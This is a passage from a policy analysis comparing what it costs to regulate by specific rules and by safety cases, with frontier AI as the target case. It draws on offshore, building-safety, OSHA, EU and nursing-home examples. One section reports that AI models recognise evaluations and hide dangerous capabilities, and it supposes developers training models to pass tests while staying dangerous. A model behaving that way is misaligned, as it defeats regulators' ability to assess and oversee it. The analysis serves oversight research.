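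NOPSEMA's accounts don't show what a safety case review costs. It spent A$53.0 million during the year and had about 171 staff. Dividing the spending by the 114 safety cases gives about A$465,000 each, which far overstates the cost of a review because the same budget paid for 80 safety inspections, the regulation of oil and gas wells, environmental plans, investigations and some work on offshore electricity.

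The cost of a review can't be worked out from the fees either. Operators of most installations pay a levy for every year that the safety case remains in force, whether or not they revise it. NOPSEMA charges separately for a safety investigation only when the cost exceeds A$30,000, so the levy must also pay for cheaper investigations. A regulator that wanted to know what its reviews cost would have to record the hours spent on each one, as HSE does.

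### Certificates for high-rise housing in England

In English housing, safety reviews are fairly cheap, but there are a lot of them. Under the Building Safety Act 2022, the Building Safety Regulator can call on those responsible for an occupied high-rise block to apply for a building assessment certificate. To decide on the application, it considers whether they are managing the building's fire and structural risks, drawing on the safety case report they have to prepare.

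Asked what applicants pay for the regulator's time, the minister for building safety said that the average cost of a decision was £23,084 on 1 December 2025 (Dixon, 2025, *Buildings*). That is about an eighth of the average for the five offshore examples. But the regulator had received 1,838 applications, and deciding all of them at that average would cost £42.4 million. The 216 offshore safety cases would cost about the same, £42.5 million, at 593 hours each and the 2026 rate.

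The regulator had decided only 614 applications, a third of the total, approving 166 and refusing 448. At the average cost, it had spent about £14.2 million on these decisions, or £85,000 for each certificate it issued. Refusals are useful if they identify badly managed buildings, but they can also create more work. In July 2026, the regulator was considering a fast track for reassessing refused applications, according to the roofing trade body NFRC (2026).

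That month the regulator also announced that it would change its approach. Propertymark's *Higher-risk building reforms aim to make safety processes more proportionate* (2026) reports that assessments were taking twice as long as the regulator had expected, and that it had refused 66% of applications so far that year. Applicants had often shown that they had procedures but had not given enough evidence that they were managing the risks. Until it settles the new arrangements, the regulator will call in new applications only where necessary.

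The Building Safety Regulator (BSR) intends to start its assessments with organisations responsible for several high-rise buildings and to choose other cases according to risk or information it receives (Mills & Reeve, *Building safety*, 2026). It will also give more help to residents who manage their own buildings (Specification Online, *BSR introduces more targeted approach for higher-risk building assessments*, 2026). Starting with the larger organisations could save time if one company manages all its buildings in the same way. The extra help will take staff time at first but might reduce the number of bad applications.

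This regulator had more reviews than it could handle and responded by doing fewer. The difficulty may be partly temporary, since both the regulator and the applicants were new to the system. HSE's offshore division also fell behind its plan in the early years. The refusals are also partly due to the regulator asking a harder question. Many of the refused applicants could probably have passed a check for written procedures alone, which would have taken much less time.

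These certificates have a different purpose from the regulator's approvals for building work, though people often confuse the two. Builders need an approval, at a stage called Gateway 2, before they can start construction or certain other work on a high-rise. The industry has persistently complained about long waits at this stage, and BCLP's *Building safety updates on consultations concerning scope of HRB work* (2026) reports that the waits continue despite several attempts to reduce the backlog. The regulator has sent some of these applications in batches to outside engineering firms, and early results in the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data January 2026* (2026) suggest this is much faster.

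The consequences of delay also differ. A slow Gateway 2 approval holds up construction, while a slow certificate decision leaves people living in a building whose safety management the regulator hasn't yet assessed. Gateway 2 waiting times are therefore weak evidence of how long it takes to review a safety case for an occupied building.

### How to compare the two methods fairly

None of these figures compares the same hazard under specific rules and under safety cases. The average British offshore review takes about 24 times as long as the average American workplace inspection, but much of the difference must come from comparing oil platforms with ordinary workplaces. The two refinery figures are more comparable, but the American rule is management-based. Nobody has published the hours needed to check a refinery against purely specific rules, possibly because no regulator thinks such rules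 would be enough.

A better study would use the same sites for both methods. A regulator could choose 40 similar chemical plants and assign two teams to each, one to check the plant against a set of specific rules and the other to review its safety case. Neither team would see the other's findings. Hours vary so much from site to site that comparing the methods on different plants would require many more plants.

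Both teams would record how long they spent on each task, including questions, visits and follow-up. The rule-checking team would also record requests for exemptions. The study should last about five years, to cover plant modifications and at least one full revision of each safety case, and to give both teams time to gain experience.

The study would also need some measure of quality, because otherwise a team could appear efficient by doing poor work. A third team could examine a few of the plants very thoroughly and list the serious faults that each method had missed. The study would be expensive, and the companies would have to prepare for two kinds of assessment, so a regulator would probably have to pay them to take part.

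HSE's existing records might give a cheaper but less complete answer. A chemical site has to submit a safety report once it holds more than a certain quantity of a dangerous substance. Sites just above and just below that limit should have similar hazards, but only those above it have their safety reports reviewed. *Competent Authority guidance on cost recovery for COMAH activities* (HSE, 2025) says that HSE's invoices list the hours spent on each activity. Researchers could add up the hours spent on reviews, inspections and investigations over five years for each group and compare the totals.

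The comparison would show how many hours safety reports add for the regulator at otherwise similar sites, and whether shorter inspections and fewer accidents to investigate offset some of those hours. It wouldn't show what it costs to check purely specific rules, because the smaller sites also have to manage their own safety under fairly general duties. Some companies may also keep their stocks just below the limit to avoid writing a report, and they may differ in other ways from companies that don't.

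## What it costs to write rules and to describe an adequate safety case

Buhl and colleagues also suggest that describing an adequate safety case might cost a regulator less than writing specific rules. This is harder to test than the claim about reviews, because regulators don't bill anyone for writing a rule. Most of the evidence is therefore about how long regulators took to write their texts, how many people worked on them and how much they had to add later.

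### The steps of an American rulemaking

OSHA, the agency that conducted the 1,000-hour refinery inspections, is well known for writing rules slowly. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the usual steps in writing an OSHA rule.

OSHA first announces that it is considering a rule, often by asking the public for information. Its staff and contractors then visit workplaces to find out whether employers have the technical means to control the hazard and whether they can afford to. Courts have held that OSHA must answer both questions separately for every industry the rule would cover. Employers can usually refuse these visits, because OSHA doesn't make them under its inspection powers. If staff want to survey a whole industry, they need at least a year to develop the survey and get the White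 House budget office to approve it.

OSHA also has to assess the risk to workers and estimate the rule's costs and benefits. If the rule would significantly affect many small businesses, the agency must consult a panel of their representatives, which takes several months. The White House budget office then reviews the draft. A witness quoted in Littler's *Senate Hearing Examines Problems with Pace of OSHA Rulemaking* said this review takes from a few months to a few years.

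After that, OSHA publishes the proposal and invites comments. It usually also holds hearings, where a judge presides and may let opponents cross-examine witnesses. Once OSHA issues the final rule, anyone it harms has 60 days to challenge it in court. After losing in court twice over its early benzene rules, OSHA took seven years to issue a permanent one. Some of the people GAO interviewed thought that such defeats had made the agency nervous about writing rules.

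A regulator of frontier AI would have far fewer workplaces to visit. It would still need evidence that test protocol P detects dangerous models, and the companies it regulates could easily afford to sue.

### How long the steps take

GAO timed 58 significant rules that OSHA finished between 1981 and 2010. On average, 93 months passed between the first public announcement and the final rule, about 54 of them before OSHA published a proposal. A rule on scaffolds took 19 years. The quickest rule, an update of chemical exposure limits that a court later struck down, took 15 months.

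The average leaves out any work before the announcement and any rule that OSHA hadn't finished. When GAO reported, OSHA had been working on a rule for silica dust since 1997 and one for beryllium since 2000. (It issued the silica rule in 2016.)

According to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*, OSHA takes 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and two to five times as long as some other agencies. That would put these agencies at roughly one and a half to five years. Rules can also move faster when Congress or a court sets the timetable. Nine of the 58 rules had such timetables and took 55 months on average, though Congress had excused at least three of them from some of the usual steps.

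These figures include waiting time as well as work. OSHA normally assigns at least five people to a rule. If five people worked on nothing else for 93 months, at 1,500 hours a year each, they would spend about 58,000 hours, nearly three times the 20,000 in the invented example. If they spent a third of their time on it, the total would be about 19,000. Nobody knows which is closer, because OSHA often put one rule aside to work on another. Revae Moran, who directed the GAO study, told Safety+Health in *A delayed process* that the effect of these shifts was "not documented anywhere". Hours worked by contractors, lawyers and White House staff would add to either total.

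### Rules that nobody updates

The law that created OSHA required it to adopt existing national standards within two years, without the usual consultation. Hundreds of its requirements still drew on about 200 standards written by industry and professional bodies, and GAO found that the vast majority of these had not changed since OSHA adopted them, even though equipment had changed over the decades. The law doesn't require OSHA to review them, and changing one means going through the full rulemaking procedure. Leaving them alone saves OSHA staff time, but employers and workers are left with rules written for older machines.

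Other agencies have found this easier. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review certain pollution limits regularly, and EPA officials told GAO that this helps them get the work done. Officials at the Mine Safety and Health Administration said that their inspectors, who visit every mine at least twice a year, already know much of what a rule-writer needs. This somewhat supports the idea that a regulator can learn from its cases before writing rules, although these inspectors learned by checking mines against existing rules, not by reviewing safety cases.

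Sometimes a regulator never issues the rule. A statement to the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labour policy, says the Chemical Safety Board urged OSHA to write a rule on explosive dust. Two years later, while OSHA was still working on one, sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Georgia and killed 14 workers. Even if OSHA had worked at its fastest, it might not have prevented the explosion, since only five of the 58 rules took less than two years and the refinery would have needed time to comply.

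When OSHA has no specific rule, it can rely on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. It did so in 2009, after a holiday crowd crushed a shop worker to death. This duty is a principle that must be applied case by case, so a regulator that chooses specific rules but can't write them quickly enough may have to pay for case-by-case judgement anyway.

### The text behind British offshore safety cases

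Britain's 1992 offshore regulations can be stated in a sentence. An operator had to show that it had adequate systems for managing safety and that it had reduced, or would reduce, the risks of major accidents to the lowest reasonably practicable level. But the government took until November of that year, 52 months after the Piper Alpha disaster, to make the regulations.

OSHA issued its process safety rule, which covers similar hazards on land, in the same year. GAO says the rule took 4.3 years, or about 52 months, although the start and end dates it lists are more than five years apart. The British and OSHA periods don't start from comparable events, and a public inquiry did much of the preparatory work for the British regulations. Still, the comparison gives no sign that a government can introduce safety cases much faster than a management-based rule. The British regulations also went through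 some of the same steps, including a cost-benefit analysis by HSE's economists.

HSE then needed supporting rules. The most important for this comparison were the Prevention of Fire and Explosion, and Emergency Response Regulations of 1995, which came with an official code of practice. As these regulations were coming in, Aberdeen University researchers surveyed senior managers at 21 offshore companies for an evaluation that HSE published that year. The managers' most common worry about the new system was a return to prescription, meaning detailed rules about what to do. They mostly blamed the fire and explosion regulations and the code, rather than the safety-case regulations. One manager thought the supporting rules could weaken the safety case.

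Those fears may have been exaggerated. HSE's economists expected parts of the fire and explosion regulations to reduce the burden on companies, so they slightly lowered their estimate of the total cost. But the managers were right that a system built on a broad aim had quickly acquired more detailed requirements.

In the first reviews, HSE's assessors also found general problems that affected more than one installation, such as the question of how thorough a numerical risk assessment had to be, especially for drilling rigs. There were no meaningful performance standards for fire and gas detection, or for fireproofing. HSE expected to raise some of these problems with industry bodies. Without these standards, assessors would have to decide in each case what was good enough.

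HSE still has to write a lot to regulate offshore safety cases, although the attraction of the method is that the regulator doesn't have to write everything down. Today it publishes a set of principles for assessing safety cases, a separate set of procedures for its assessors, and guidance on risk assessment, ageing installations, changes to an accepted safety case and its own part in the design of new installations. New versions of the regulations came out in 2005 and 2015, the second prompted by an EU directive.

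Most of HSE's guidance is probably cheaper to produce than an OSHA rule of the same length, because HSE can revise instructions to its own assessors without holding hearings or making new law. But much of the cost of a good rule comes from finding out what works, and HSE also has to know that before it can tell assessors what to accept.

### Europe's technical standards for AI

The EU is trying to get others to write the technical details of its AI rules. Its AI Act sets broad requirements for "high-risk" systems and leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards. These are European standards that the Commission requests, checks and lists in the EU's Official Journal. If a company follows one, authorities presume it has met the corresponding legal requirements.

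In May 2023, the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the AI standards. Their joint committee had hoped to finish in two years instead of the usual three to five, according to CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request*. The committee missed the first deadline, April 2025. The next was August 2025 according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, but August 2026 according to the Council of the EU's slides, *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The committee missed both dates for nearly all of the standards.

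The first standard reached the Official Journal's list in October 2026, 41 months after the request. The rest were still in development. It covers quality management, so it mostly specifies processes for companies to set up. Checking compliance with it will probably take more judgement than checking a filing date.

Too few people doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The committee has members from organisations in more than 20 countries, and Smith, in *What happened*, calls it one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Size brought its own difficulties, because members had to reach consensus and many had never drafted a standard. By March 2025, the work was heavy enough for the committee to publish advice on managing stress, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025) reports. (ETUC is the European Trade Union Confederation, which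 takes part in the drafting.)

Rule-writers can evidently postpone some of their set-up work too. In October 2025, the standards bodies took emergency measures, which they set out in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They asked for a small group of experienced members to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided that a draft could skip the final vote if it did well in public consultation, in which case the committee would deal with the comments in the next version. They had also stopped registering proposals for unrelated AI standards until the consultation on the requested ones was over, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025).

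The regulator also has work to do when an outside body drafts the standards. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said that seven of its officials were registered to follow the committee. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. The Commission also examined an existing international standard on AI management and rejected it, partly because it used "risk" in a different sense from the Act. Finished standards need another official review before they take legal effect.

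The EU also pays some of the participants. Four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers together receive about €4.2 million a year for standards work of all kinds. The Commission doesn't say how much of that goes to AI, or how many hours its own officials have spent.

The argument over who writes the standards also takes up officials' time. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained that large companies dominated the committee and that too little of its work was public. The European Ombudsman put 13 questions to the Commission, which answered in 17 pages. The matter was still open in late November 2026, when the Ombudsman called for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

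Partly because the standards were late, the EU postponed its rules for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in certain regulated products to August 2028. Regulators could in principle have judged companies directly against the Act's broad requirements without waiting for the standards. The delay spared companies from guessing what the requirements meant, but left the public without their protection in the meantime.

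None of these standards is for frontier AI. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models and was instead directing their developers to a code of practice. Following the code doesn't give a developer the same legal presumption as following a harmonised standard.

### What guidance on AI safety cases has to cover

The code of practice shows how a fairly broad text can create demand for a longer one. In October 2026, more than a year after the code came out, the EU published the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on a single commitment about who within a company is responsible for managing large-scale risks from its models. The report interprets the text, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and adds a detailed checklist. It concentrates on one of the commitment's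 three measures because that one most needed clarifying.

Guidance on safety cases for frontier AI is at an earlier stage, and much of it comes from researchers. Buhl and colleagues described the four parts of a safety case, and Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument it could use. A regulator could borrow both with little work. It could also add a few instructions based on reviews that outsiders have already done, such as requiring a description of the system and ruling out survey answers as broad as "below 50%". Each instruction would take perhaps a few hours to write and could save days of review.

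The regulator would need much longer to answer the difficult questions, which differ for each of the four kinds of argument. A developer arguing that its model is too weak to be dangerous needs to know how hard it must try to bring out the model's hidden abilities, while one relying on monitoring needs to know how often the monitors are allowed to fail.

Some of these questions also make rules expensive to write. A regulator has to know whether protocol P works before it can accept a safety case that relies on P, just as it would before requiring P in a rule. It can save considerable work by asking the developer to do the research, but its reviewers still have to judge whether the research is good.

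### Saved or postponed

A regulator that chooses safety cases probably avoids some set-up work permanently. It can skip much of the procedure that slows OSHA down, at least for guidance that isn't legally binding. It also doesn't have to write requirements for situations that never arise. For example, if no developer asks reviewers to trust the judgement of an AI adviser, the regulator never needs guidance on that argument.

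Other costs are only postponed. HSE's assessors found that fire-protection standards were missing after the safety cases had arrived, and somebody then had to write them or do without. Postponing such costs may still suit a new regulator with few staff, but a budget based only on the first version of the guidance will be too small.

The break-even caseload depends heavily on how many hours the rules and the guidance take to write. In the invented example, it falls from about 8 a year to about 4 if later additions bring the guidance from 5,000 hours to 15,000. It rises to about 21 a year if the guidance stays at 5,000 hours but the rules take 58,000, as they would if five people worked on them full time for as long as an average OSHA rule takes.

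Better records could narrow that range. HSE's hourly rate for offshore work already includes the cost of maintaining guidance, so HSE must have some estimate of that cost and could publish it separately. For rules, an agency would have to log hours, including those of lawyers and contractors, from the rule's first proposal through any court case and later amendments.

Reviewers of safety cases would also need to log the hours they spend on questions that other developers' cases would raise, such as whether protocol P works, separately from the hours they spend on one developer's facts. These general hours are the postponed part of the set-up cost. Researchers could add them to the hours spent on guidance and supporting rules over five or ten years, and compare the total with what it cost to write and update specific rules for a similar hazard. Similar totals would mean that safety cases had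 only postponed the cost, while a much lower total for safety cases would mean that the regulator had saved the difference.

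## Whether the cheaper check still tells the regulator about safety

Hours and fees measure what a regulator spends on a check, but a cheap check is worth little if dangerous systems pass it. A company can comply fully with a specific rule and still be dangerous, and a reviewer can accept a safety case whose conclusion is false. The best evidence on how consistently inspectors apply rules comes from nursing homes, where researchers have sent two sets of inspectors to the same building and compared their findings.

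### Thirty-one standards and a thousand rules

In 1987, Australia began to judge nursing homes against 31 broad standards, such as whether staff respected residents' dignity. Most American inspectors had to check homes against more than a thousand federal and state regulations. In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) report that inspectors applied the Australian standards consistently. The researchers had expected the standards to be too vague for this.

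Their team studied 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria. One of two experienced nurses visited each home at the same time as the government's two or three inspectors, and the two sides could not discuss the standards during the visit. Each side then rated every standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action. The reliability of their total scores was 0.93 before they discussed their differences and 0.96 afterwards, where 1 means perfect consistency. Even on whether a home was "homelike", which sounds like a matter of taste, they gave the same rating in 88% of homes before any discussion.

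American researchers had also compared two teams' findings at the same homes:

| Place | Homes | Time between visits | Violations that both teams cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | about 30 days | 8% of all those cited |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | none | 58% of all those cited |
| Tennessee | 21 | one day | 25% of those the first team cited |

Homes might have fixed some problems between visits, but in Tennessee the second team found twice as many violations as the first.

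These percentages leave out every rule that both teams thought the home had met, so they make the American inspectors look worse than the Australian measure would. Suppose two teams check the same 500 rules and each finds 20 violations, 5 of them in common. They agree on only 5 of the 35 violations, or 14%, but on 470 of the 500 rules, or 94%. Braithwaite and Braithwaite partly answer this objection. The Australian raters agreed about as often on bad ratings as on good ones, and for 12 of the 31 standards, fewer than half the homes complied.

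A fairer comparison comes from within Wisconsin, where pairs of professionals rated nursing homes on just 11 criteria and reached a reliability of 0.78. People could evidently judge American homes fairly consistently when they had only a few things to judge. Those ratings had almost no relation to the number of violations government inspectors cited.

The Australian inspections were also quick, averaging 6.5 hours a visit, or between 13 and 20 staff hours. American inspections took many more staff hours, and the official teams in Tennessee averaged nearly nine people. Australia's vaguer requirements therefore took less time to check, which is the opposite of what Buhl and colleagues would expect. But American homes were larger, and Australian inspectors made more return visits to homes that worried them.

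### What inspectors do with too many rules

Braithwaite and Braithwaite watched inspectors on more than 100 visits in the two countries. The American inspectors ignored most of their thousand regulations. They noticed problems, searched for regulations to cite, and marked the rest as met without reading them. One team rated a home as meeting every dietary standard because the food problems looked too serious to investigate in the time available. Two weeks later, a dietician found that the home had broken many of those standards.

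Managers could also learn from detailed rules what to prepare. If inspectors counted how many residents joined in activities, staff could wheel in residents who were asleep. One administrator said that "you can achieve paper compliance without real compliance". An AI developer could do something similar by training its model to do well on test protocol P while leaving it otherwise dangerous.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite acknowledge that their samples were small, that every study had design flaws, and that their conclusion "may simply not be true". The Australian inspectors may also have agreed with each other partly because they didn't look very hard and so overlooked the same dangers. American inspectors watched staff hand out medicines and often found errors in 10% of cases or more. The Australian visits consistently missed such errors.

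There are other reasons to be cautious about applying the result to AI. Australian inspectors could ask residents whether they liked the food, and 93% of the homes' nursing directors had taken a course on the standards. Nobody can judge a model's ability to help make a weapon by looking around and talking to people, and experts disagree about what precautions would be adequate. The Australian homes also did not have to write safety cases. The study is good evidence against long lists of rules, but a regulator could avoid the problems of a long list by writing five rules instead of a thousand.

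*Making tax law more certain* argues that rules give certainty in simple, stable areas, but that in complex, changing ones the law should make broad principles binding and use rules to help people apply them. A frontier AI law following this approach could set a strict filing deadline but still require a developer that passed protocol P to meet the principle that its model must not pose unacceptable risk.

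### Arguments written to show that a system is safe

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that someone can always find a way to argue that a system is safe, whether or not it is. People who set out to prove safety look for evidence of it and interpret what they find as support, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. She proposes that approval no longer be based on arguments for safety.

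Leveson prefers methods that look for ways a system could cause harm. *All we can do is find problems* (Surfing Complexity, 2020) reports Leveson's view that hazard analysis can reveal problems but can never prove that there are none. In the invented example, employees who have to show that a model is harmless will probably report the tasks it failed, while those who have to find out how it could do harm will keep changing the tasks until it succeeds at one.

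Reviewers may be vulnerable too. A post in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, describes a reader given hundreds of pages written by people who know the subject better. The reader can't follow half of it, but may accept the conclusion because honest people have obviously worked hard on it. Ladkin (2014), in the same discussion, doubts that the charge of confirmation bias against safety cases can be made meaningful. Still, a regulator whose staff know less than the developer's should worry about the situation the post describes, whether or not it is confirmation bias.

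Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study safety cases, think some criticisms of the method rest on false premises, such as the idea that companies write safety cases only at the end of development. But they find the risk of confirmation bias credible. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence of safety cases' benefits, and say the same of most other safety work.

### The Nimrod safety case

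Leveson's main example is the Nimrod aircraft whose loss Haddon-Cave investigated. It caught fire after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had ignited on contact with something hot, in a part of the aircraft the crew couldn't reach.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), published by the UK government, contains Haddon-Cave's full findings. The defence company BAE Systems and a team from the Ministry of Defence wrote the safety case, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to the Review, the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The Review's summary records that they left 40% of the hazards "Open" and another 30% "Unclassified".

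These findings closely fit Leveson's argument. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that the task had been to document the aircraft's safety, not to look for gaps in it. Leveson's testimony on offshore drilling, published as the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, uses the Nimrod as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe.

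However, the Haddon-Cave Review found that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson replies that confirmation bias is the reason British and Australian offshore regulators challenge safety cases so rigorously, and that Leveson says too little about the regulator's role. Wilkinson is hardly neutral, having worked for HSE's offshore division and helped to design Australia's system. But the Nimrod is a poor test of independent review, because the ministry that operated the aircraft also helped to write its safety case. HSE's offshore queries did lead to some changes in equipment.

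Wilkinson also points out that rules have the same weakness. They imply that anyone who follows them will be safe, which is just as hard to prove.

### What a better review would cost

A reviewer could have found some of the Nimrod's problems in about an hour by insisting on seeing the full list of hazards and counting the open ones. But the reviewer would have needed the original documents. According to News Sniffer's *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*, BAE Systems gave officials and QinetiQ a "misleading impression" of its assessment of the hot-air pipes.

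Finding the fire risk itself would have taken longer. A reviewer following Dallas's "deep thin slice" might have picked one fuel pipe, traced it through the documents and then inspected it on the aircraft. That might have taken a few days, and the reviewer would have needed luck or skill to choose the right pipe.

Confirmation bias needs a different remedy. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) says that a good safety case must also examine why the system may be unsafe. The regulator could require this at little cost to itself. But *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that people find it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias, so telling developers to be more self-critical is unlikely to be enough.

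The regulator could instead give a few of its own specialists the sole task of showing that the system is dangerous. If they spent 200 hours on each safety case, the hypothetical review would take 800 hours instead of 600, and the break-even caseload would fall from about 8 to about 6. This change is fairly small because reviewing safety cases already took much longer than checking rules.

### What approval takes for granted

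Adding specialists helps only if they can obtain good evidence. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines proposals to regulate frontier AI the way the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines. The FDA makes a company test a new drug and uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. Carpenter and Ezell argue that this approach depends on several conditions that frontier AI may not meet.

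Tests can measure a drug's risk to the liver because researchers have studied such effects for decades, so they know what to look for and can estimate how often harm occurs. An AI model, however, may cause harm in ways that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this problem to the stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

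The FDA also knows what it is approving, because a drug is a particular molecule and results from thousands of patients apply to every batch. But other companies can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools after its release, so the original test results may no longer apply.

Regulators must also be able to see what companies do. Clinical trials are hard to hide, because drug companies must register the drug and many outside doctors and statisticians take part. An AI developer can run tests privately and has reasons not to share the results. If it runs ten tests and reports the best three, an official checking the filing will see nothing wrong. A reviewer of a safety case might ask about the other seven, but only after learning that they exist.

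Even the FDA has trouble with this. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

They leave open the possibility of approval for AI. Training the largest models takes so much computing power that a regulator could learn about them from the companies that supply it, and better tests may come. Some of the missing conditions would also suit specific rules. For example, a rule could require developers to register every safety test before running it. Officials could check the register cheaply, and people reviewing safety cases would know which results to ask for.

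### Tests that a model can recognise

Unlike a drug, an AI model may behave differently because it recognises a test. When Carpenter and Ezell wrote in 2024, this was mostly a worry about future models. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside researchers found that advanced models could often tell tests from ordinary use. Some models wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, and in some experiments they misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed this recognition.

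Recognition doesn't make a rule harder to check, but it makes the result less informative. Suppose the rule about protocol P now has a pass mark, which a model meets if it can't do the dangerous tasks. Of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous. P exposes 90 of these, and all 900 harmless models pass. A model that passes then has a 1.1% chance of being dangerous (10 out of 910), compared with 10% before the test.

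Now suppose that half of the dangerous models recognise the test and hide their abilities. All 50 of these pass, along with 5 of the other 50. A model that passes now has a 5.8% chance of being dangerous (55 out of 955). By Barrett and colleagues' ratio, a harmless model is now only 1.8 times as likely to pass as a dangerous one, down from ten times. The official still spends 20 hours on the check and correctly finds that the developer complied.

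The regulator could change the rule to require tests that models don't recognise as tests, but it would have to define such tests and update the definition as models improved. Safety cases don't avoid the problem, since Buhl and colleagues expect early ones to rest on tests of dangerous capabilities too. Their advantage is that a reviewer can ask the developer to show that its model wasn't hiding dangerous capabilities. But if nobody knows how to show this reliably, the reviewer has to refuse many harmless models or accept some dangerous ones.

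### Adding the cost of wrong decisions

To include mistakes in the comparison, a regulator can add their expected cost to the cost of each case:

full cost per case = staff cost + (chance of a wrong decision × harm it does)

Take the same 1,000 models, with half of the dangerous ones recognising protocol P. Staff time costs $500 an hour. Wrongly allowing a dangerous model does $100 million of harm on average, and wrongly refusing a harmless one does $10 million. Suppose reviewers of safety cases catch 20 of the 55 dangerous models that pass P, and wrongly refuse 18 of the 900 harmless ones. The average costs per case are then:

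| | Rule with a pass mark | Safety-case review |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | $10,000 | $300,000 |
| Dangerous models allowed | 5.5% × $100 million = $5,500,000 | 3.5% × $100 million = $3,500,000 |
| Harmless models refused | $0 | 1.8% × $10 million = $180,000 |
| Total | $5,510,000 | $3,980,000 |

Reviewing a safety case takes 30 times as many staff hours as checking specific rules, but it costs about $1.5 million less per case once the harm is included. With these figures, safety cases are cheaper at any caseload, because they also cost less to set up.

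The result depends on how many dangerous models the reviewers catch. Their extra staff time and wrong refusals cost $470,000 per case, so they have to catch at least 5 of the 55 to offset that cost. If they caught none, the rule would be cheaper above about 5 cases a year, compared with about 8 when the comparison includes only staff hours.

Reviewers could also do worse than the rule. The rule stops the 45 dangerous models that fail P, but a reviewer might believe a developer's explanation for a bad result, which is the danger Leveson describes. If reviewers accepted 10 of those 45 and caught none of the dangerous models that pass P, they would allow 65 dangerous models, compared with 55 under the rule. The average review would then cost $6.98 million, and the rule would be cheaper above 1 or 2 cases a year.

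The extra specialists are easier to justify. Their 200 hours cost $100,000 per case. If the average harm from a dangerous model is $100 million, they are worth employing if they stop more than one additional dangerous model per 1,000 cases. For a product whose failures cost $1 million, they would have to stop more than 100 per 1,000 cases.

A regulator that considers only its own budget will spend too little on avoiding wrong decisions. To account for the harm those decisions cause, it needs to know how often its staff are wrong. It could start by copying the nursing-home study and having two teams review the same safety case separately. This would take another 600 hours per case. If the teams reached opposite decisions on 10% of cases, one of them would be wrong each time, so their average error rate would be at least 5%. The rate could be much higher, because the teams might both be wrong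 on cases where they agree.

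## How much reviewing frontier AI would require

Lawmakers have so far mostly avoided asking officials to decide whether a frontier model is safe. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains that the laws of California, New York and Illinois concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The institute, an American think tank, considers mandatory transparency the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Transparency is also cheap for the state because lawmakers don't have to find out which precautions work before they write the law, and officials don't have to judge each developer's safety argument afterwards. But the savings come largely from leaving out the hardest decision, which is whether a model is safe enough to release.

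Even so, officials need more than a calendar to enforce them.

### Filing dates and judgement in the same law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, defined by the same computing and revenue thresholds as in the Illinois law. Each developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how it decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous and how it protects unreleased models from theft. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report that ranges from trivial details, such as the languages the model supports, to summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

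Most of these duties have a part that a clerk could check and a part that takes judgement:

| Duty in SB 53 | What a clerk could check | What takes judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Whether it is online and mentions all ten topics | Whether its methods would work |
| Follow the framework | Whether the promised documents exist | Whether the developer really did what it promised |
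| Report on each new model | Whether the report appeared by the release date | Whether a modified model is different enough to need a new report |
| Summarise risks from internal use | Whether the summary arrived on schedule | Whether it leaves out anything important |
| Report critical incidents within 15 days | The dates | Whether the event was a critical incident, and when the developer discovered it |
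| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Very little | Whether a statement was misleading, and whether the developer made it reasonably and in good faith |

SB 53 doesn't require anyone to decide whether a framework's methods would work. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the law sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. As in Illinois, a developer can therefore comply by faithfully following a weak framework.

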